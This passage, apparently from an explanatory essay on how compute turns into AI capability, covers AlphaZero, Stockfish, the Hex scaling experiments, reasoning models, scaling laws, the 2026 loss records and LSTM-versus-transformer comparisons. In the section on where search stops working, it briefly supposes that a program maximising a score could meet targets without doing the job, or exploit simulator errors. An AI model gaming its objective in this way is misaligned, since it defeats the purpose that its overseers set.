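Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The search improves on the network's first guess, and the network learns to make the improved guess straight away, which gives the next search a better starting point.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
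|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The training times were short because DeepMind used so many chips. It used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. For chess, playing the games took about 45,000 chip-hours and adjusting the network took fewer than 600, so nearly all the chip time in training AlphaZero went to the search used to play the games.

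Once trained, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. It did far more arithmetic on each position and examined fewer that followed from hopeless moves. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which passes a single evaluation up the tree, so one large error by a neural network could decide the move. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the errors tend to cancel out.

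The chess score amounts to a lead of about 100 Elo points, though the conditions didn't suit Stockfish. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and a fixed minute per move kept it from saving time for difficult moves. In a 1,000-game rematch with more normal time controls, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

People still supplied the rules, the grid layout of the network's input and a few settings such as the maximum length of a game. The network design came from earlier work on Go. It used convolution, which suits Go because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Convolution suits chess less well, since pawns only move forward and a queen can cross the whole board, but the design still worked. The method carried over between games, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess can't play Go well, so each new game needs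 its own training run.

### Stockfish's small network

Volunteers copied AlphaZero's approach in an open project called Leela Chess Zero, and for a while Leela was as good as any chess program. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their program. According to the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, this network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best network, and Stockfish, which also runs on a phone, has been the top program ever since.

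The small network succeeded because people designed it to suit the search. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the network updates its previous calculation instead of starting again for each position. It also uses whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary processors handle quickly. If a network 100 times smaller lets the program examine 100 times as many positions, the number of positions doubles between six and seven times. At 50 points per doubling, the large network's better evaluations would have to add more than 330 points to make up the difference.

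The result is only partly the rejection of scale and win for human knowledge that the blog post describes. The engineering helped, but the small network learned its evaluation from huge numbers of computer-generated positions, and in later versions many of these came from Leela's games. In 2024 the developers deleted Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, which contained human opinions about which positions are good, but kept the human work on how to search and how to use the processor.

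### An exchange rate between training and inference

AlphaZero can improve by training longer or by searching longer at each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex has very simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Training them all took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

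Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar patterns that other researchers found in Connect Four and Pentago.

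Jones notes that a simple contest gives almost the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps Hex works like this, with each agent drawing on a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

Jones then varied the amount of search at each move on the 9×9 board. Ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times the inference compute, so these three agents would play equally well:

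| Training compute | Inference compute per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 225 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 1 |

Jones had expected inference compute to be much cheaper than training compute. His eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The best balance depends on how much work the system will do. Let T be the training compute, q the inference compute per move and N the number of moves the system will ever make. The total is T + Nq. At Jones's exchange rate, q falls in proportion to T^(−1.18), since 15 is about 10^1.18. The total is then lowest when

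T = 1.18 × Nq

or when a little over half of all the compute goes on training. A program that will play one match should train briefly and think for a long time, while one with millions of users should do the opposite. The rate can't hold for ever. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions, which leaves room for barely more than two tenfold steps in training, and no search can be smaller than one position.

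OpenAI's spending in 2024 was far from this balance. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly four times as much on inference as on its final training runs. Language models may have a different exchange rate from Hex, so this doesn't mean OpenAI trained too little.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which uses more inference compute on each question. Developers train them mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward reasoning that leads to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training raised its experimental model R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model's answers grew much longer during training.

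Running a model many times can help further. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, R1-Zero's score rose to 86.7%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Roughly halving the errors took about six doublings of compute for R1-Zero and seven for o3. As in chess, steady gains required multiplying the computation repeatedly. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* puts o3's reported cost in the higher-compute setting at about $30,000 per puzzle.

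The same post contrasts o3 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient released in 2025. The model had only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and could solve only the type of puzzle it was trained on. Sapient reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of some much larger systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later measured 32% on its hidden puzzles and found that the hierarchical design contributed little. More of the performance came from having the model repeatedly revise its answer, which also uses inference compute.

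### Where search stops working

Search works poorly when there are too many options. Go has about 250 possible moves per position, so even ideal pruning would leave nearly 8 billion positions at eight plies, 2,600 times as many as in chess. AlphaZero reduced the number by learning which moves were worth considering. If only five moves per position are worth considering, eight plies come to fewer than 400,000 positions, even without pruning. Language has far more options than Go. A model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments at each step could write 10⁵⁰ different passages of ten fragments. It explores only passages to which it already assigns a high probability, so if it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right idea, it will need about a million attempts.

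Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. With a perfect checker, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of success, and 90 attempts give it a 99% chance. On a harder problem, suppose only one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. Wrong answers that pass will outnumber right ones by ten to one, and extra attempts won't change that ratio. Voting doesn't help either if the model's most common answer is wrong.

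*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* contrasts chess, where the rules settle who has won, with ordinary companies, which struggle to say what they are trying to achieve. When companies set targets, people find ways to meet them without doing the job, and a program searching for the highest score could do the same.

Each attempt also has to be quick. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours because it could work out the exact result of each move from the rules. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take 84 years to make as many. Engineers can build a simulator to speed this up, but it will have errors, and a thorough search is likely to find plans that work only because of those errors.

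## Learning: how training computation becomes capability

AlphaZero learned from its searches only because training stored their results in the network's parameters. Language models also store what they learn in their parameters, but they learn from text, which already exists and needs no simulator. Developers can train them on text for months, and the error falls along a curve smooth enough to plan a budget around.

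### One small correction after another

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability p. Its error on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The average error over many tokens is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

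Suppose a toy model can predict only three next words, "chocolate", "music" and "Tuesdays", and gives each a score of 0. The right word is "chocolate". Because the scores are equal, its probability is one third, and the error is 1.10. The training program then raises the score of the right word and lowers the others, each in proportion to how far off its probability was. With a step size of 0.3, the score for "chocolate" goes up by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2 and the other two go down by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. This raises the probability of "chocolate" to 40% and cuts the error to 0.91.

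In a real model the scores depend on billions of parameters. The program works backwards through the network to find out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all at once:

new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is one parameter, ∂L/∂θ is the slope of the loss L as that parameter changes, and η is the step size. The steps have to be small because the slope is accurate only near the parameter's current value, and because a correction that helps the model predict text about chocolate may make it worse at predicting text about music. The program repeats this correction with new batches of text, many thousands of times for a large model. Nobody decides what any parameter should stand for, whereas Cyc's staff had to define every entry.

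Each token costs about six FLOP per parameter, two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections. Training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about a quarter of a researcher's annual pay at the H100 rental price in the first section.

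### The scaling law

Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise do well by memorising. When they train a series of models of one design, each with more compute than the last, the results usually lie close to a scaling law:

L(C) = E + a C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The positive constant a sets the size of the reducible loss, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows.

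The E term is needed because even the best possible model can't predict everything. For fair coin tosses, that model gives heads and tails 50% each, so its loss stays at ln 2, about 0.69 per toss, however big it is. Ordinary writing is more predictable than that in some places and less in others. For example, nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish "My sister's name is". E depends on the kind of text and on how the model cuts it into tokens.

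The exponents for language models are small, which makes progress expensive.

| Exponent α | Cut in reducible error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times |

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it from the bend in the curve, and a wrong estimate distorts any calculation that uses it. If loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and E is 1.9, the model has eliminated 45% of its reducible error. If E is really 1.5, the model has eliminated only a third. The law is a pattern found in experiments, and no theory guarantees that it will hold far beyond the largest run in the series.

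### From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed budget can train a big model on a little text or a smaller one on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working at OpenAI, advised putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their recipe would make the model about five times larger and use about twice as many tokens. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in step, by a factor of 3.2 each. They fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

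L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

They then tested it by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
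| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of data added nearly five times as much to its prediction error as its shortage of parameters did. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the error slightly, but its additional training data lowered it by more. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, Epoch AI estimates Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

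*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that attributes the first recipe's error to three choices. First, Kaplan's team used small models. Second, they left the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of their count of model size. This table is a trivial part of a large model but can be more than half of a small one, so leaving it out made the small models look smaller than they were, and the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Third, they gave every run a warm-up of the same length, the opening stretch in which the step size rises gradually, and this used up too much of the short runs.

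The two recipes nearly agree at the scale of the original experiments. But when compute grows ten-thousandfold, Kaplan's recipe makes the model 830 times larger, while the second makes it only 100 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the second recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. This assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's recipe, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they had. The switch required only better-designed experiments, not a new architecture or faster chips.

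Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but doesn't count the computation needed to run it. As with the Hex programs, heavy use justifies more training, so a company with many users does better with a smaller model trained on more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

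### Comparing two designs

Suppose an old design has reducible error a C^(−α₁) and a new one has b C^(−α₂). Both predict the same tokens, so E is the same for both and drops out. If a developer spends C on the old design, the new one matches it with some other amount of compute, C′, for which

b C′^(−α₂) = a C^(−α₁)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/α₂) C^(α₁/α₂)

The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is C/C′, so

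f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α₂) C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain can still be large, because small exponents turn small differences in error into large differences in compute. With both exponents at 0.10, a design that has 10% less reducible error at the same compute needs 2.9 times less compute to match the other design's error.

If α₂ is larger than α₁, the gain grows with C. For example, with α₁ = 0.10, α₂ = 0.15, a = 79 and b = 708, the designs tie at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten.

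| Compute spent on the old design | Old design's reducible error | New design's error with the same compute | Compute the new design needs to match the old | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.00 | 2.82 | 10¹⁷ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 0.35 | 10²¹ | 10 |

A laboratory that tested the new design only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would reject it, since it needs ten times the compute to do the same job. To discover that the design is better, the laboratory would have to run experiments at least a thousand times larger, or run enough small ones to measure both slopes and then trust the extrapolation. Real architectures differ in their exponents, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers in the next section shows.

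A scale-dependent improvement also has no single size. In the table, the gain at 10²² is 10 because the old design uses 10²² and the new one uses a tenth of that. If the new design uses 10²² instead, the old one needs 3.2 × 10²³ to match it, and the gain is 32. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure progress in this second way, using last year's scaling curve to estimate how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's model. In his invented example, this year's model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the old methods would need 10²⁶, a gain of 3.3. If the company had run its new methods with last year's 10²⁵, the old ones would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, so the gain would have been 2.5, and the rest of the 3.3 came from the bigger run.

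The choice of baseline can make progress appear even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the new design's advantage over the old one in the table would grow by 60% a year. That growth would count as progress if the old design were the baseline, but progress measured against the new design would be zero.

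### The loss records of 2026

Leading laboratories had long kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, hoping that developers would use loss to agree on common limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, that predictor's loss is the measure to track.

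The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

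The speed-up is surprising under the scaling law. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error shrinks by the same percentage, so the absolute drop should get smaller each year. Unless the record is misleading, OpenAI's compute or methods must have improved unusually fast.

The curve may be partly misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have adjusted the figures for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

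gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. On this view the steep part of the line is a company catching up, and it should flatten again.

Anthropic's record gives this some support. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's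 loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Catching up can't explain a speed-up at a company that hadn't fallen behind, so if Anthropic's speed-up is real, there was another cause as well.

Whether more compute alone could have produced the drop in loss depends on the floor, E, which Pachocki lists as unknown. Suppose the exponent is 0.15, close to what Hoffmann's formula implies, and the loss starts at 0.90, about where GPT-4o was. If E were zero, a drop of 0.156 would take 3.6 times the compute, less than the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. If E were 0.5, the same drop would take 27 times the compute. OpenAI's graph has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP instead. Until somebody publishes one, outsiders can't say how much of the drop came from bigger runs.

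### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic has released one figure about compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, which he said has contributed more than the growth in raw compute. Public estimates of what these models cost to train had mostly been too high.

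At the rental price and chip efficiency in the first section, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $310 million. That is around 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. McCandlish, now at Anthropic too, clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies improve capability mainly by making each training run larger. If they did, a developer at the frontier should have been using about as much compute per run as outsiders assumed. The figure is weaker evidence against the broader view that capability depends on computation. A run of just under 10²⁶ FLOP is still about 170 times the size of Chinchilla's, and some of the better methods may work only at that size. The claim also covers only "most" models, and in a reply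 to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more. Experiments take compute too, and in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish calls compute an important foundation of AI research, though he argues that the size of a single run is a poor guide to capability.

Anthropic also has an interest in being seen as efficient, and it has not published compute figures for individual models. Without those figures, outsiders cannot use a scaling curve to determine how much of a Claude model's performance came from better methods.

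### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards it for correct answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much pretraining loss leaves out. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
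|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On Epoch AI's original index the gap is 18 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but doesn't limit how high it can be.

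*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead to reinforcement learning. Some of that lead must come from inference compute, since o3 is a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Progress sped up around then on three of its four measures of capability. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on.

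Loss and capability have since diverged in the other direction. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, while the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. Then in 2026 the loss fell sharply, but neither that index nor METR's own showed a matching change in trend. The best explanation so far, which METR's researchers call a possible one, is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so a model that gets better at this can score higher on tests without predicting text any better.

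Part of the mismatch arises because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether the program works, and a better model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, a fifth of OpenAI's yearly improvement before 2026, but a program that almost always failed now usually works. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a capable model can still have high loss. A model that never writes the letter Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero, has infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

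It is unclear whether reinforcement learning can keep improving models without better pretraining. Raschka thinks of pretraining as supplying the knowledge that later stages teach the model to use, which suggests that those stages will eventually run out of knowledge to work with. Larsen and colleagues think the later stages alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outdoes human AI researchers.

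Pretraining may also run short of text. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and one of 10²⁸ needs 180 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was around 300 trillion tokens. Under Hoffmann's formula, even an infinitely large model trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have an error 0.16 above the floor, which is two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible error. Better or synthetic data, which somebody has to produce, could lower that limit.

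## Experiments on which architectures gain most from scale

Between 2012 and 2023, researchers found ways to train language models to the same standard with far less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured the improvement using more than 200 models that various teams had tested on the same collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they put the total gain at about 22,000-fold.

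Nobody has observed a gain of that size directly. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say their data contain no example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the gain in experiments on small models, but all the improvements they tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. For improvements they didn't test, published estimates give a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (described below), 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. All four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

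Both results could be right if the improvements save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Ho and colleagues' main formula rules this out by assumption. It takes Hoffmann's scaling law and shrinks the errors from limited model size and data by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the size of the model. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. The historical record therefore can't show whether newer methods help large models more, and finding out takes experiments at several sizes.

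### Testing components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped single components for older or simpler alternatives. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Component | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Applied before each layer instead of after | 1.87 |
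| Optimiser, the rule for turning slopes into corrections | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the formula inside each unit | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the step size | Several common choices | less than 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply as neatly as is usually assumed. Tests of individual components implied that a transformer with an old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule would need 3.55 times the compute of a modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in its original one because the surrounding parts don't fit it. Testing an old component among new ones can likewise make it look worse than it was, so single-component tests tend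 to overstate progress.

### LSTMs and transformers

The biggest change of the period was the move from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so any detail that drops out of the summary is lost. A transformer keeps a record of every token in the passage and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the relevant ones when it predicts the next token. It can also process a whole passage in parallel during training.

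Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on web text: LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers with the four older components put back. The LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 million to 29 million. For each family, they searched for the best step sizes, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a scaling law. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. The errors below are calculated from the fitted formulas.

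| Design | Scaling exponent | Reducible error at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Reducible error at 10²² FLOP, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Old-style transformer | 0.089 | 2.82 | 0.83 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Replacing the LSTM with a modern transformer cuts the reducible error by 17% at the smaller budget and by 42% at the larger one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. With these slopes, the gap roughly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold.

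The slopes for the two kinds of transformer are almost the same, at 0.089 and 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as equally useful at every scale. This is an approximation, because even that small difference would multiply the modern design's advantage by 1.8 if compute grew a millionfold.

### Extrapolating to 2023

On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, a notable language model took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by 2023. They extended their curves to that budget and added two gains they hadn't tested: one from switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, which they calculated from Hoffmann's formula, and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

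| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefits depend on scale make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large budgets got most of the benefit of the better methods.

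The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might account for the difference, but the difference may not be real. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the earlier estimate is about ten times too high. New methods tend to appear in bigger training runs, so a statistical analysis can wrongly attribute gains from compute to the method.

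Other estimates give a partial check at intermediate scales. The fitted curves put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 budgets, while Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 60-fold advantage from Ho and colleagues' paper, but that figure appears to be an older machine translation result that the paper quotes. The paper's own estimate was 7.2-fold, with a range from 3.3 to 46, and it assumed that transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

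### Whether architecture changes the slope

Earlier work suggested that architectures gain about equally from scale. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error fell with more training examples in several fields. Within each field, better architectures and optimisers lowered the error curve but did not change its slope. Bansal and colleagues reported similar results for machine translation in 2022. If the same were true of compute, small tests would be enough to choose between designs.

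The results were different for speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in voice commands, using up to 23,000 hours of recordings. The scaling exponent for compute was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the reducible error took 63.5 times the compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times for a transformer. The LSTMs did better at small sizes. Both designs approached the same minimum error, which suggests that the recordings set this limit rather than the network.

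The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Hestness and colleagues plotted error against data and Droppo and Elibol plotted it against compute. In Hoffmann's formula, let s be the exponent for model size and d the exponent for data. If a developer always divides compute between the two in the best way, the exponent for compute is

α = sd / (s + d)

Hoffmann's exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, give a compute exponent of 0.154. Suppose another design improves less with extra parameters, so that s is 0.20, but improves at the same rate with extra data. Its compute exponent is 0.117. If the models were large enough, both designs' reducible error would fall at the same rate as data increased. But halving that error would take about 90 times the compute with the first design and 380 times with the second.

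Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made the broadest comparison. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and then trained them further on language-understanding tasks. The ordinary transformer had the steepest improvement in loss as compute increased, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. One of these was the Evolved Transformer, a variant that a computer search had discovered. These are the two designs' scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

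| Model size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A team that tested only the small size would have picked the wrong design. Performer, which approximates attention to reduce computation, gained much less from extra size than the ordinary transformer did. Going from base to large lowered Performer's loss from 2.23 to 2.16 and the transformer's from 1.75 to 1.61.

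Models with similar loss could also differ widely in how well they performed tasks. At its largest size, the MLP-Mixer, a descendant of the multi-layer perceptron, reached a loss of 1.61, as good as the large transformer's, but scored only 58.9 on SuperGLUE, nearly 20 points lower. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE's tasks generally require the part of the network that reads the input to relate different pieces of it to one another, which some designs, such as convolutional ones, are poorly equipped to do. They suspect that risks like these explain why most leading language models stayed close to the original transformer.

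The fitted slopes are only a rough guide, however. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the large ones saw too little text for their size. The slopes also come from straight lines fitted without subtracting a floor. The results show that rankings change with size, but the slopes aren't reliable enough to use as exponents in a forecast.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

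By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Gundlach and colleagues' largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimated gain. When they made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for more than half of the gain across that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

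If the 7.9-fold gap grows at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply, it reaches about 420-fold for an LSTM trained with the 2023 budget. If the two exponents differ only in the same proportion as in speech, it reaches about 70-fold. The speech results therefore suggest that the gap could be at the lower end of this range.

These LSTMs also may not have been typical. The largest one stored 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. That table took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the part that carries information from one token to the next. In the largest transformer, the table took up less than half of the parameters. A slope measured on networks like these may not hold for a large LSTM, in which the table would be a small part. During training, corrections also passed back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM,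 compared with the full 128 in the transformer. On the other hand, passages of 128 tokens are short, and a transformer's ability to look back at any token is more useful in long ones.

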